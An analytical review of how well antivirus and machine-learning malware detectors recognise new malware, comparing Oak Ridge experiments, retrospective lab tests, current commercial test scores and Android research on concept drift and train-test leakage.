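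About 23% of the new executables escaped all eight detectors, compared with 2% of the public ones. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, only about 2% of the new files would have escaped them all. *Beyond the Hype* shows the same overlap in two products, where the learned endpoint product flagged about 153 of the 159 new files that the static network product flagged. Some of the new files evidently had whatever learned detectors respond to and others lacked it, so the average recall hides two rather different groups.

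### Recognising malware or flagging the unfamiliar

Every file in the new group was malicious. A product that flagged half of all unfamiliar programs at random would have had a recall of about 50%, similar to that of the learned products. Whether the learned products did better than random flagging depends on their false positive rates.

The "near-perfect precision" that *Beyond the Hype* emphasises for all four products is partly a result of the test set, in which 72% of files were malicious. The static network product had an overall precision of 95.7%. With the same recall (55.2%) and false positive rate (6.4%), its precision would be only about 9% on the network in the cost simulation, where 1.16% of files were malicious.

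The paper does not list false positive rates by file type, but they follow from its results table. There were 400 malicious and 200 benign 32-bit executables. The static network product had a recall of 69.0%, so it flagged 276 of the malicious ones. Its precision was 81.4%, so it must have flagged 276 / 0.814 = 339 files in total. The other 63 were benign, which is 31.5% of the 200. The same calculation for the other products gives these rates:

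| Product | New malicious executables flagged | Benign 32-bit executables flagged | Benign 64-bit executables flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, endpoint | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Learned, endpoint | 48.6% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Learned, network, static | 39.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Learned, network, sandbox | 55.3% | 3.0% | 0% |

The sandbox product was about 18 times as likely to flag a new malicious executable as a benign 32-bit one, so it clearly did more than flag unfamiliar programs. The learned endpoint product also distinguished the two, though less sharply. The static network product flagged new malicious executables only eight percentage points more often than benign 32-bit ones, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 16 points. Much of its success with new malware could therefore have come from a general tendency to flag 32-bit programs.

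The choice of benign files complicates that reading. The researchers deliberately favoured "tricky" ones, mostly small utilities that an earlier research tool had often mistaken for malware, so the test exaggerates the false alarms that an ordinary user would get. These utilities came from a research group rather than a download site, so they may have been nearly as unfamiliar to the vendors as the new malware was. That would make them close to the missing control group, but the paper does not report their results separately.

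The paper also doesn't separate the 403 new malicious files into 32-bit and 64-bit. None of the products flagged any of the 182 benign 64-bit executables (last column of the table). If most of the malicious files were 64-bit, they should be compared with these rather than with the 32-bit benign files, and the static network product did much better than it seems.

At first sight *AI ATAC 1* removes the doubt. Since it had equal numbers of malicious and benign files, the false positive rate follows from two published figures:

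false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The false alarm rates range from 0.01% for Tool 4 to 0.68% for the algorithm. These rates cover all file types, and several detectors rarely or never flagged anything except executables, so the rates for executables alone were probably higher. But even if all of the algorithm's 341 false alarms were executables, and executables made up only a quarter of the benign files, its rate for executables would be below 3%.

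However, the researchers took their benign files from download sites such as Softpedia and FileHippo, and from Maven, a repository of Java software. They chose these sources because they considered popular software trustworthy. Because the software was popular, vendors probably had much of it in their training data or on their lists of harmless programs. The low false-alarm rates therefore show that the detectors rarely flag popular software, but give little evidence of how they treat harmless programs that the vendors had never encountered.

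A proper control would be a set of harmless programs written for the test and kept on the same isolated network. Four hundred would be enough, because a false positive rate of 5% would then have a margin of error of about two percentage points, small enough to compare the rate with a recall of 28% to 60%.

### How new the new files were

The two Oak Ridge experiments had similar results. Signature products caught 3.5% of the new files in one and about 4% in the other, and the sandbox product caught 55.3% and 59.4%. However, *AI ATAC 1* is not an independent replication, because its new files came from the earlier project. It attributes about 1,000 new executables to *Beyond the Hype*, which describes only 403. Neither paper explains the difference.

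Reusing the files also creates a risk that vendors had obtained some of them in the meantime. There is no sign of this in the results, since at least one of the signature products should have caught far more than 4% if the files had leaked.

A more serious uncertainty is how closely the files resembled known malware, since a file kept on an isolated network can still have familiar contents. *Beyond the Hype* also tested another group of 27 files that imitated the methods of professional attackers. The signature product flagged 18 of them, more than any machine-learning product did. This surprised the researchers, who think its signatures probably already covered a well-known toolkit related to these files. So a signature product can detect most of a group of files made for the test if they have enough in common with older software.

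None of the four products flagged any of 199 files with an unusual structure, which should also have been new to every vendor. The learned endpoint product's recall was therefore 63%, 49% or zero, depending on the group of new files. This variation is much larger than the difference between any two learned products on the 403 executables, and it makes a single figure for "recall on new malware" hard to defend.

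The signature product's low score on the 403 executables suggests that few of them contained code its signatures covered. Learned models can respond to looser resemblances, though, and neither paper measured how similar the new files were to public malware. The papers also don't give the number of distinct programs behind the files. The recall of 48.6% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points if the 403 files were independent, but a far larger one if they were variants of ten programs, because a detector that recognised one variant of a program would probably recognise the others.

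Isolation has the drawback of cutting products off from their makers' servers, such as the ones that identified Bad Rabbit. Neither Oak Ridge experiment included a product that relied on such a connection. Some malware also does nothing without internet access, which particularly handicaps detectors that watch programs run. In *AI ATAC 1* the researchers made little effort to check that the malware worked as intended. A connected product might therefore catch more new malware than these results suggest, but it might also raise more false alarms if its maker's servers treat rare files as suspicious.

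Bridges and colleagues contrast their findings with an April 2022 AV-TEST report, which put the industry's average recall on "zero-day" malware at 99.8%. They consider such commercial tests so easy that the results don't distinguish one product from another. The missing connection and the meaning of "zero-day" may each explain some of the gap. Some laboratories keep the files unknown in a different way, by testing products last updated before the malware appeared.

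### Altered ransomware and programs written by AI

Other researchers have tested new files on VirusTotal, where a file is no longer secret once it is uploaded. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) mainly studied how the verdicts of more than 65 engines changed over time. For one part of the study, they used 236 benign files and 120 altered versions of two known ransomware programs.

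According to the summary in *Beyond the Hype*, the engines' recall and false positive rates both ranged from about 25% to 100%. The engines also detected more over time. All 120 test files were derived from two programs, and they were new variants rather than new families. The experiment can therefore show that engines differ widely, but it gives a poor estimate of recall on new malware in general.

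Zhu and colleagues also compared 36 products with their versions on VirusTotal. The VirusTotal versions detected more of the malware on average but raised more false alarms, so results from VirusTotal do not apply directly to the products customers install.

Language models have since made it easier to produce new programs. In *MalGEN* (2025), researchers submitted malicious programs written by several language models to more than 75 engines on VirusTotal. Depending on the model, the median program triggered three to five engines, and the mean detection rate was 3.8% to 7.1%. The researchers conclude that existing detectors do not adequately capture the structure of the programs' behaviour.

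The detection rates are low, close to those of the signature products at Oak Ridge, but they do not establish that explanation. The average covers engines that use very different methods, and some may not analyse the file type in question. The learned endpoint product in *Beyond the Hype* would have scored zero on any file that was not an executable. At least one of the language models, CodeGemma-7B, was also small and is now far behind the best. Its programs triggered more engines than average, but they do not show what a model from late 2026 would write.

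*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) examines how closely generated malware resembles real malware, a question the Oak Ridge papers leave open. PowerShell is a scripting language built into Windows. The researchers compared scripts written by language models with the real malware that served as a reference. The text often differed considerably, but the scripts still behaved as intended. The paper does not give a detection rate, but a signature that looks for particular text could miss such a script, while a detector that monitors scripts as they run may still recognise its behaviour.

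Evidence from customers' computers looks much better for the detectors. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples with some connection to AI, from ransomware partly written by a language model to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in its file name. The team then searched for them in records from customers' computers between December 2024 and June 2025. It found twelve, and the company's product had raised an alert for all of them.

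Detecting all twelve samples is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 74%, and seven of the samples were variants of a single ransomware family, FunkSec. Unit 42 drew its samples from its own analysis reports, VirusTotal and published research, so the collection could not include malware that everybody had missed. The company was reporting on its own product, and it does not say which files were already known when they reached a customer.

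In one case, the layers did work in sequence. The most widespread of the twelve, a fake recipe application, appeared at more than 50 organisations. It carried a digital certificate, and static detection did not flag it at first. Behavioural analysis found it suspicious, and a sandbox on the company's servers gave the final verdict. An offline test, like those at Oak Ridge, would not have included that last step.

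### How often new malware occurs

The researchers chose what share of the malware in the Oak Ridge tests was new. New malware made up about 16% of the malicious files in *Beyond the Hype* and 2% in *AI ATAC 1*. Bridges and colleagues think that even 2% may be higher than the real-world share, and they call for a large study to find out.

In Unit 42's counts, 97% of the AI-linked samples never appeared on customers' computers. Most were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies had used to test their own defences, or conventional malware with an AI theme. A large number of new samples in a public collection is therefore not evidence that users often encounter new malware. The 3% that did appear does not indicate how much malware is new, because the team selected samples for their connection to AI, not their novelty. The records also end in June 2025, before the increase in AI-assisted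 attacks in the autumn of 2026.

The seven FunkSec variants show how AI could raise the number of new files without producing much that is substantially new. Somebody compiled all seven from a shared codebase within six days in January 2025, and each had its own hash. Unit 42 takes the pace as a sign that a language model helped, but this is weak evidence, because a programmer can also build seven versions of a program in a week without help.

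The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has more recent information, though about attacks rather than files. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, summarises the agency's findings for the year to August 2026, when it received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks. Most successful attacks still used familiar methods. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on an application open to the internet or a remote-access service. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that on 24 November the agency described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

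These statements do not show how many malicious files were new to detectors. A phishing email is a familiar method, but its attachment may be a program nobody has seen before, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not need malware at all. The agency considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028.

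Rare files can still matter if they do more damage than common ones, and *AI ATAC 1* roughly calculates how much more. When every malicious file could do at most $1,000 of damage, Baseline 2, a signature product, was the cheapest of the six endpoint products. The researchers then assumed that 1% of malware was new, or about six files per computer per year. The learned products began to cost less than both signature products once the maximum damage from a new file reached about $35,500. Bridges and colleagues warn that their cost estimates look too high overall, partly because the model treats each computer as the first in the organisation to encounter the malware.

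## Laboratory tests of products frozen before the malware appeared

In a retrospective test, a laboratory stops a product's updates on a certain date, cuts its connection to the vendor's servers and tests it on malware that first appeared after that date. The product has no signature written for these files, so it can detect the malware only with what it already contains, such as generic signatures, heuristics, behaviour monitoring or a learned model. The files come from actual attacks, whereas malware made for a test may differ from what criminals use.

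The method depends on knowing when a file first appeared. Laboratories use the date they or a shared database first recorded it, but a vendor may have had the file earlier. This is a serious concern if the malware is dated one day after the product was frozen, but hardly matters if the gap is two years.

Exaggerated advertising was one reason to develop such tests. Marx wrote in *Retrospective testing* that some marketers claimed their scanners' heuristics detected up to 95% of new viruses, while small tests suggested 15% to 55% for most scanners. To measure the detection rate properly, Marx collected old updates of about 20 programs.

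### Three weeks before the deadline and one week after

Virus Bulletin, a British security magazine that also tests antivirus products, added a comparison of this kind to its regular reviews in February 2009. *VB RAP testing* (Hawes, 2009) describes the method, called RAP for "Reactive and Proactive". Vendors had to submit their products by a deadline. Virus Bulletin collected malware first seen in each of the three weeks before the deadline and in the week after it, and tested every product on all four sets. The three earlier sets show how well a vendor keeps up with malware that laboratories are already exchanging. The last set should consist mostly of files that no vendor had seen when it submitted its product.

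The earlier weeks serve as a control. If a product catches 95% of the malware from each of the three weeks before the deadline but 60% from the week after, the missing signatures probably explain most of the drop, because the files come from the same sources and the product has not changed. The Oak Ridge experiments did not match their public and new files in this way.

Hawes expected detection to decline slightly over the weeks before the deadline and more sharply after it. Trial runs broadly followed this pattern, but many products did worse on malware from three weeks before the deadline than on malware from the last week before it. Hawes blames such oddities on factors ranging from sample selection to national holidays, and advises readers to wait for repeated tests.

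The overall RAP score doesn't show the drop because it averages the four weeks, three of which measure detection of older malware. The product in the example would score 86.25%, and so would a product that caught 90% in each of the earlier weeks and 75% in the last, although the second product is much better at detecting new malware.

Virus Bulletin was still running the test almost seven years later. Its *VB100 Comparative Review on Windows 10 Pro 64 Bit* (2015) called one product's coverage of malware from the earlier weeks superb, and noted a decline to "respectable levels" on the later malware.

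### Thirteen products and 1,200 new files

The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives lists ten retrospective tests in its online index, *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests*, the first from May 2009 and the last from 2015. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014*, the laboratory froze 13 products on 7 March 2014 and kept them offline. It then collected 1,200 widespread malicious files, one per variant, that first appeared shortly after that date.

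Each product first scanned the files. The testers then ran every file the scan had missed to see whether behaviour monitoring would stop it. A product got no credit if it blocked only part of what the malware did. The final scores ranged from 57% for AhnLab to 98% for Bitdefender, with a median of 84%.

Some products left the decision to the user, and AV-Comparatives counted each of these cases as half a success. eScan, for example, blocked 851 files by itself, asked the user about 348 and missed one:

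score = (851 + 348 / 2) / 1,200 = 85.4%

On its own, the product had blocked 71%. Half credit for asking overstates how well a product recognises malware, because a product that asked about every unfamiliar program would score 50% without recognising anything. This makes little or no difference to most products' scores, but in the 2015 round Emsisoft's product asked about 667 of 1,463 files.

The laboratory also counted false alarms on harmless files. In 2014 these ranged from one for ESET to 16 for AhnLab, which also had the lowest detection score, so the leading products did not achieve their results by flagging everything. Behaviour monitoring produced no additional false alarms when checked on 200 popular programs, but, as at Oak Ridge, using popular software makes this a weak test.

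### How much the choice of malware changes the score

Scores also depended heavily on how soon after the freeze the malware appeared. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2011* (2011) used malware that appeared within about a week after the freeze, while its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) used malware that appeared within about a day. The table also includes AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), the last round on the laboratory's list.

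| Round | Products | New files | Detected by scanning alone | Including files stopped when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 12 | 9,003 | 41–68% | Not tested |
| March 2012 | 18 | 4,138 | 47–95% | 51–97% (11 products) |
| March 2014 | 13 | 1,200 | Not given | 57–98% |
| March 2015 | 12 | 1,463 | Not given | 47–99% |

Eleven vendors had products in both the 2011 and 2012 rounds, and all of these products detected more by scanning alone in 2012, with gains of 22 to 34 percentage points in seven months. AV-Comparatives attributes the higher scores to the shorter period and to its use of a single file per variant. Some products may also have improved, but such a uniform increase suggests that the change of method was the main cause.

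Malware that appears the day after a freeze is presumably often a modified version of malware vendors already know. AV-Comparatives, describing a later test, reported receiving up to 300,000 new samples a day, most of which were variants of the same malware with different hashes or were unsuitable for testing. The laboratory grouped similar files to avoid counting the same malware repeatedly, but it did not report separate results for new families, so a product could score 98% and still detect new families poorly.

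A product's score could change considerably from one year to the next, even when the test method was much the same. Microsoft's fell from 75% in 2014 to 53% in 2015. Each round used more than 1,000 files, so chance alone cannot explain a difference that large. Either the product had become worse at detecting new malware, or the malware of March 2015 was harder for it to detect.

The published range probably makes the industry look better than it was, because vendors could decline to take part. Eight did so in August 2011, including McAfee, Sophos and Symantec, and AV-Comparatives suspected that many of the missing products would have done poorly without a cloud connection. Five vendors had also stayed out of the previous year's test, according to AV-Comparatives' *Proactive/retrospective test* (2010). But the choice of malware may have made the products look worse, because the laboratory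 chose malware that had spread widely, and malware that most products block from the start has less chance to spread.

### High scores before AI became a selling point

The 2012 round is the most useful for comparing methods, because it reports the results of scanning the files and of running them separately. Most products caught most of the new malware before it ran. Eleven vendors asked the laboratory to include behaviour monitoring, which raised detection by 6 to 29 percentage points for seven of their products and added nothing for the other four. PC Tools had the largest gain, from 53% to 82%. Kaspersky's product detected 90% by scanning and 97% in total.

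AV-Comparatives credits these results to generic signatures, heuristics and behaviour monitoring. None of its reports on the four rounds in the table mentions machine learning, although some vendors may already have used it internally. High scores on new malware therefore predate the marketing of AI detection. If a vendor advertises that its learned detector catches 95% of new malware, that figure alone does not show that the detector outperforms the products of 2012 or that machine learning improved detection.

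At Oak Ridge, by contrast, signature-based products caught only about 4% of the new files. The AV-Comparatives products could use more methods, and they were tested on widespread malware whose relatives the vendors had probably seen.

### A model from 2015 against later attacks

In its *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), the British laboratory SE Labs retrospectively tested CylancePROTECT, a product its maker marketed as AI. The copy tested had a model from May 2015 and ran without updates or internet access. SE Labs used five variants from each of nine malware families that had appeared in well-publicised attacks: Bad Rabbit, Cerber, GhostAdmin, GoldenEye, Locky, NotPetya, Petya, Reyptson and WannaCry.

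The product stopped 43 of the 45 files. With only two misses, it must have stopped at least three variants of every family, including Bad Rabbit, which Windows Defender had at first let through. The files appeared 11 to 33 months after the model, and 25 months after it on average. No signature for them could have existed in May 2015, even if the dates of their first appearance are off by a day or two. The result is good evidence that a learned detector can do more than match known files.

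Cylance commissioned the test and chose and supplied the models. SE Labs selected the malware independently and did not share it with the company until the test was over. However, the attacks were already famous, so Cylance could have tried its old models on the same malware families in advance and offered one that did well. There is no evidence that it did. SE Labs got similar results with three later models, but these also came from Cylance.

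The number of cases is also small. If the 45 files were independent, detecting 43 of them would be compatible with a true detection rate between about 85% and 99%. But a model tends to catch or miss the variants of a family together, so it is more realistic to count the nine families than the 45 files. Even detecting all nine would be compatible with a true rate as low as 66% if the families were independent. They are not fully independent, since GoldenEye is a later version of Petya and NotPetya reuses some of Petya's code. Most of the nine families are ransomware, so the test gives little information about other kinds of malware.

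The average lead of 25 months, which SE Labs calls the "predictive advantage", is the time between the creation of the model and the first sighting of the malware. It therefore depends on which malware the testers picked. If they had used only files from February 2018, any model from May 2015 that caught them would have had a lead of 33 months. The average doesn't show when the model would have stopped working. SE Labs also lists a lead for all 45 files, although the product missed two of them.

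SE Labs tested harmless software by downloading 50 popular applications and visiting 50 popular websites. The product quarantined one application, a spreadsheet viewer, but the laboratory did not count this as a false alarm because the viewer came bundled with potentially unwanted code. If none of the 50 applications counts as a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate for such software could still be as high as about 7%. The model's training data could not have included the 2018 versions of these programs, which makes this a somewhat harder test than one with an updated product. But the data may well have included earlier versions from the same publishers.

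The SE Labs test had no comparison product either. A signature product frozen in May 2015 would have shown how much of the malware could be caught with older rules, and AV-Comparatives had never tested products on malware two years newer than the products themselves. The SE Labs result therefore cannot show how much better the learned detector was than its competitors.

### The dispute over cutting the cloud

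Vendors object that retrospective tests switch off an important part of many products, the ability to check suspicious files on the vendor's servers. Most computers are connected to the internet, so a customer would not normally use a product that is both outdated and disconnected.

AV-Comparatives called this objection a "marketing excuse" in several reports and gave four reasons. A retrospective test takes weeks, and by the end of it vendors would have added most of the samples to their lists. Some products that relied on the cloud still missed certain samples weeks later, even with the connection restored. Many companies disabled cloud access by policy. The laboratory also argued that the cloud usually only listed known malware, so it could not judge a completely new file.

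The first reason is convincing, because a connected product would receive new information during the test, and the laboratory could no longer tell what the product could detect on the day it was frozen. SE Labs gave much the same explanation for disconnecting CylancePROTECT. The argument about company policy still holds for some users. AV-Comparatives' *Operational Technology Protection Certification 2026* (2026) covers factories, power plants and similar sites, where computers often run without an internet connection.

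Cloud detection can recognise new malware as well as known malware. In 2017, Defender blocked Bad Rabbit because a model on Microsoft's servers had classified a file that was not on any list. AV-Comparatives no longer describes the cloud as recognising only known malware, and its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) explains that cloud detection lets vendors classify suspicious files in real time and so protect users against unknown malware. Disconnecting a product from the cloud today removes some of the largest learned models along with the lists, so an offline test can underestimate how well a vendor's machine learning handles new files.

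In the 2026 test, the connection also improved detection of malware that was not new. In early March, the laboratory tested 20 fully updated consumer products on 10,000 files that it had collected by the beginning of February. Without a connection, the products detected an average of 91.2% of the files by scanning. With one, they detected 96.8%. The improvement varied widely between products. Panda's detection rate rose from 56.1% to 88.2%, while TotalAV's rose only from 98.6% to 99.1%.

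An offline product can miss a file because the file is new or because the product has lost its connection. Even the updated version of Panda's product, when offline, catches no more than 56% of malicious files that are at least a month old, so a score of 56% on new malware would not show that a frozen version fails to generalise. Retrospective tests need a control like Virus Bulletin's, in which the frozen, disconnected product is also tested on malware from before the freeze.

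### Near-perfect scores in current tests

Most current tests allow updates and cloud access. In a live test, the laboratory typically visits malicious web addresses or opens malicious emails while the attacks are still under way, and checks whether the product prevents damage. Other tests use collections of recent files. *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* (Selinger, 2026) describes an AV-TEST evaluation that included both kinds of test. *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (AV-Comparatives, 2026) and *Security Evaluation Test Report Home Anti-Malware* (SE Labs, 2026) report live tests. The last row gives the online protection rates from the test of 10,000 files. These rates also count malware that products stopped only when it ran.

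| Test in 2026 | Products | Malicious cases | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-TEST, business products, March–April | 16 | Nearly 25,000 | 100% for seven products |
| AV-Comparatives, business products, March–April | 16 | 200 | 95.5–100% |
| SE Labs, home products, April–June | 11 | 100 | 90–100% |
| AV-Comparatives, consumer products, March | 20 | 10,000 | 99.1–99.98% |

The scores have since become even less useful for telling products apart. According to AV-TEST's *The best Windows antivirus software for business users* (2026), all 16 products received full marks for protection in July and August.

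These results are useful to a customer, who cares whether a product stops an attack and not how, but they are much less useful for judging whether the product can recognise new malware. SE Labs says it uses public malware to test a product's "familiarity with common threats" and whether its databases are current. AV-TEST calls one part of its test "zero-day", but the other, much larger part consists of malware from recent days that vendors should already have known. AV-Comparatives (2026) cautions that a score of 100% means only that a product blocked the widespread samples in that test.

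A simple calculation shows why such scores cannot distinguish quick updates from generalisation. Let g be the share of malicious files that a product would recognise without any prior information about them. Let d be the share of the remaining files for which the vendor has delivered a signature or blocked a web address before the test. Then

score = g + (1 − g) × d

The test measures the combined effect of recognition and timely updates, and many combinations of the two produce the same score. For example, a product scores 99% if it recognises 90% of new files and receives timely updates for 90% of the rest, or if it recognises only 50% and receives timely updates for 98% of the rest.

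Blocking by web address also makes these tests harder to interpret, because a product that blocks a malicious page never has to classify the file behind it. AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026) assigns each of 395 blocked or missed cases to a stage of the attack. Norton's product stopped all of them at what the laboratory calls the web layer, and Microsoft Defender stopped 99.49% there. That left only two cases for Defender's runtime protection, far too few to measure how well it works.

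Many products have more trouble stopping attacks that unfold in several steps. SE Labs tested 11 products against 75 public threats and 25 targeted attacks, which it carried out with freely available hacking tools. Only two products stopped all the targeted attacks, and Webroot's let ten through. But the test does not measure detection of new malware either. SE Labs says it does not write unique malware, and that there is no technical reason for any product to do poorly.

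Scores can also be much lower when a laboratory chooses its samples differently. KAIST CSRC, the cybersecurity research centre of a South Korean university, tested nine consumer products every quarter from the third quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. It picked samples at random from three months of collected malware, including files from public databases. On average, the products detected about 50% of the samples on download in 2024 and over 70% in 2025. Detection rates were around 90% for executables and ransomware, but only about 50% for malicious documents. When the files ran, detection rates were less than half of those on download.

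Many of the samples in the Korean test may have been known for weeks, so the results do not show that the products are bad at detecting new malware. The researchers also don't describe checking that the samples still worked, which matters most for the results on running files. They had to discard one product's first set of download results because their procedure had prevented the product from scanning the files.

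A laboratory could separate g from d by saving a copy of each product shortly before an attack appears and running it alongside the updated version on the same files. Both copies could have cloud access if the vendor also preserved its servers' models and lists from the day the older copy was saved. Otherwise, the laboratory has to disconnect the older copy and can measure only the part of g that the product can achieve offline.

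## Research tests that separate files by date or by source

Researchers who train their own detectors know exactly which files the model learned from, unlike laboratories that test commercial products. They can train a model on files from one period and test it on later ones, much as laboratories do with frozen products, or train it on one collection and test it on another. For a long time, though, many researchers divided a single collection at random into training and test sets.

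### Why a random split inflates scores

The usual method is ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles the files, divides them into ten equal parts, trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. The result is a fair estimate of how well the model will do on future files if they resemble past ones.

If a malware collection is shuffled and 90% of the files are used for training, a family with 20 files will have about 18 in the training set and two in the test set. The detector then gets credit for recognising close relatives of files it was trained on. Shuffling also puts some files from 2016 in the training set and some from 2014 in the test set, so the model can learn from malware that did not exist when the test files appeared. A detector in real use cannot do this.

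Malware and benign software both change over the years, so a trained model becomes less accurate. Researchers call this concept drift. Splitting files randomly into training and test sets hides it, because the training set then contains files from every period.

### TESSERACT's rules and results

Earlier papers had already warned about dates, but Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, turned the warning into a set of rules that later studies of Android malware commonly take as their starting point:

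- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- The benign and malicious files in each test period must come from the same span of time. Otherwise a model may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by functions that only newer versions of Android offer.
- The share of malware in the test set must be close to the real share. For Android apps the estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the researchers settled on 10%.

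The researchers applied the rules to 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016, of which 12,735 were malicious. The apps came from AndroZoo, a research archive that collects them from Google Play and other app markets. The researchers counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it and as benign if none did. They excluded apps flagged by one to three products.

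They tested three published detectors. Drebin is a linear model whose features include the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls. MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses statistics on which functions call which others. The third is a neural network with the same features as Drebin. The scores are F1 scores, calculated from precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows the results for Drebin and MaMaDroid with 10% malware in both the training and test sets.

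| Training and test apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Tested on apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The last row is the only one that follows all the rules. Part of the gap between it and the first row is due to training set size rather than drift, because the random split trained each model on about 117,000 apps and the split by date on about 58,000. But when Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the apps up to that point, it still reached only 0.82.

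The rule about the share of malware matters just as much. With 90% malware in both sets, the same split by date gave F1 scores of 0.94 for Drebin and 0.96 for MaMaDroid, but a detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.95.

To compare detectors over a whole period, the researchers introduced a measure called area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months, then

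AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2

Suppose a detector's F1 scores in four successive months are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the AUT is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6. A detector that scored 0.6 every month would have the same AUT, so AUT measures a detector's average performance but not whether it was getting worse.

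Over the 24 test months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for the neural network. Most of the loss was in recall, where the AUT was 0.48, 0.20 and 0.53 respectively. The AUT for precision was between 0.75 and 0.78 for all three. The detectors rarely flagged newer benign apps as malware, but Drebin and the neural network missed roughly half of the newer malware, and MaMaDroid missed about 80%.

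Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. When the models trained on apps from 2014 and were tested on apps from the following four years, instead of using a random split, Drebin's F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.47 and the neural network's from 0.84 to 0.36. The neural network had aged better than Drebin in the first study but aged worse in this one, so there is little reason to think that either type of model generally lasts longer. Taking benign and malicious apps from different periods, which had raised the scores in the 2018 study, now lowered Drebin's to 0.30, so breaking the rules makes a score unreliable but does not always inflate it.

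Kan and colleagues also examined Windows programs and PDF files, and describe concept drift there as less pronounced, so the Android figures are a poor guide to how quickly a Windows detector loses accuracy. Researchers nevertheless split Windows data by date too. *Toward Robust Malware Detection* (Huynh, 2026) notes that EMBER2024 has such a split.

### Near-duplicates that survive a split by date

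An app from 2021 can be almost identical to one from 2019, so separating the files by date does not keep near-copies out of the test set. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) gives an idea of how common they are. The researchers repeatedly picked an app at random and discarded all others whose features were very close to it. This removed almost half of the malware but far fewer of the benign apps.

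The effect of removing duplicates on scores varies. In *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware Datasets*, Surendran (2021) removed exact duplicates from the Drebin dataset. Recall fell only from 95% to 91% for models based on function calls and from 94% to 90% for models based on permissions.

Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, found a much larger effect when they trained a detector on older apps and tested it on newer ones. They reran a detector by Chen, Ding and Wagner, later known as HCC. In one experiment, they first trained it on apps from 2019, then tested it on new apps each month from July 2020 to December 2021. After each month, they added the 50 apps with the least certain predictions to the training data, with their correct labels.

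Liu and colleagues called a test app a duplicate if its features were identical to those of any app in the training data. Between 10% and 30% of the test apps were duplicates. HCC missed 30% of the malware when duplicates were included and 56% when they were excluded, while its false positive rate stayed at about 0.5%.

The formula for weighted recall gives a rough idea of how many malicious duplicates there must have been. Let w be their share of the malware. Even if HCC caught every one of them, then

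70% = w × 100% + (1 − w) × 44%

and w is about 46%. Nearly half of the malicious test apps, or more if HCC missed some duplicates, were therefore copies as far as the model could tell. This is only approximate, because the published rates are averages over months, but it agrees with the finding that duplicates are concentrated in the malware.

Duplicates can also change which detector appears better. In Liu and colleagues' own research on Google Play apps from 2018 to 2021, a random forest beat a neural network that analysed the structure of each app's code. Once they removed the duplicates, which often made up more than half of the test apps, the neural network performed better.

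A realistic test should arguably include duplicates, because customers receive them too. Liu and colleagues reply that signatures can usually catch known malware with fewer resources, and that a learned detector is mainly useful for the rest. This is a good reason to report results for duplicates and other files separately. But two apps with the same features can still differ in their bytes, and a hash lookup would not match them. Recognising such a copy is a modest achievement, but a list of known files can't do it.

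### Android detectors on apps up to 2025

*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except for 2015. About 37% of the apps are malicious, and these come from 1,380 families. The researchers trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. The first row gives results for apps from the last month of each training year, which the researchers had kept out of training.

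| Test apps | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014, held back | 97.5% | 98.3% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 35.9% | 1.3% |

As in *TESSERACT*, the model missed far more malware as time passed but did not raise more false alarms. Haque and colleagues suggest that benign apps behave more consistently over the years.

The decline was uneven. F1 scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered from 2019 to 2022 and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. The model never changed, so the recovery must have come from the test apps, which for some years were more like those of 2013 and 2014. The two drops may be partly due to a shortage of malware in the tests. The researchers could not find enough for 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and F1 falls when the share of malware falls, even if the detector is no worse. But average recall,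 which does not depend on that share, also declined steeply, which shows that most of the loss was real.

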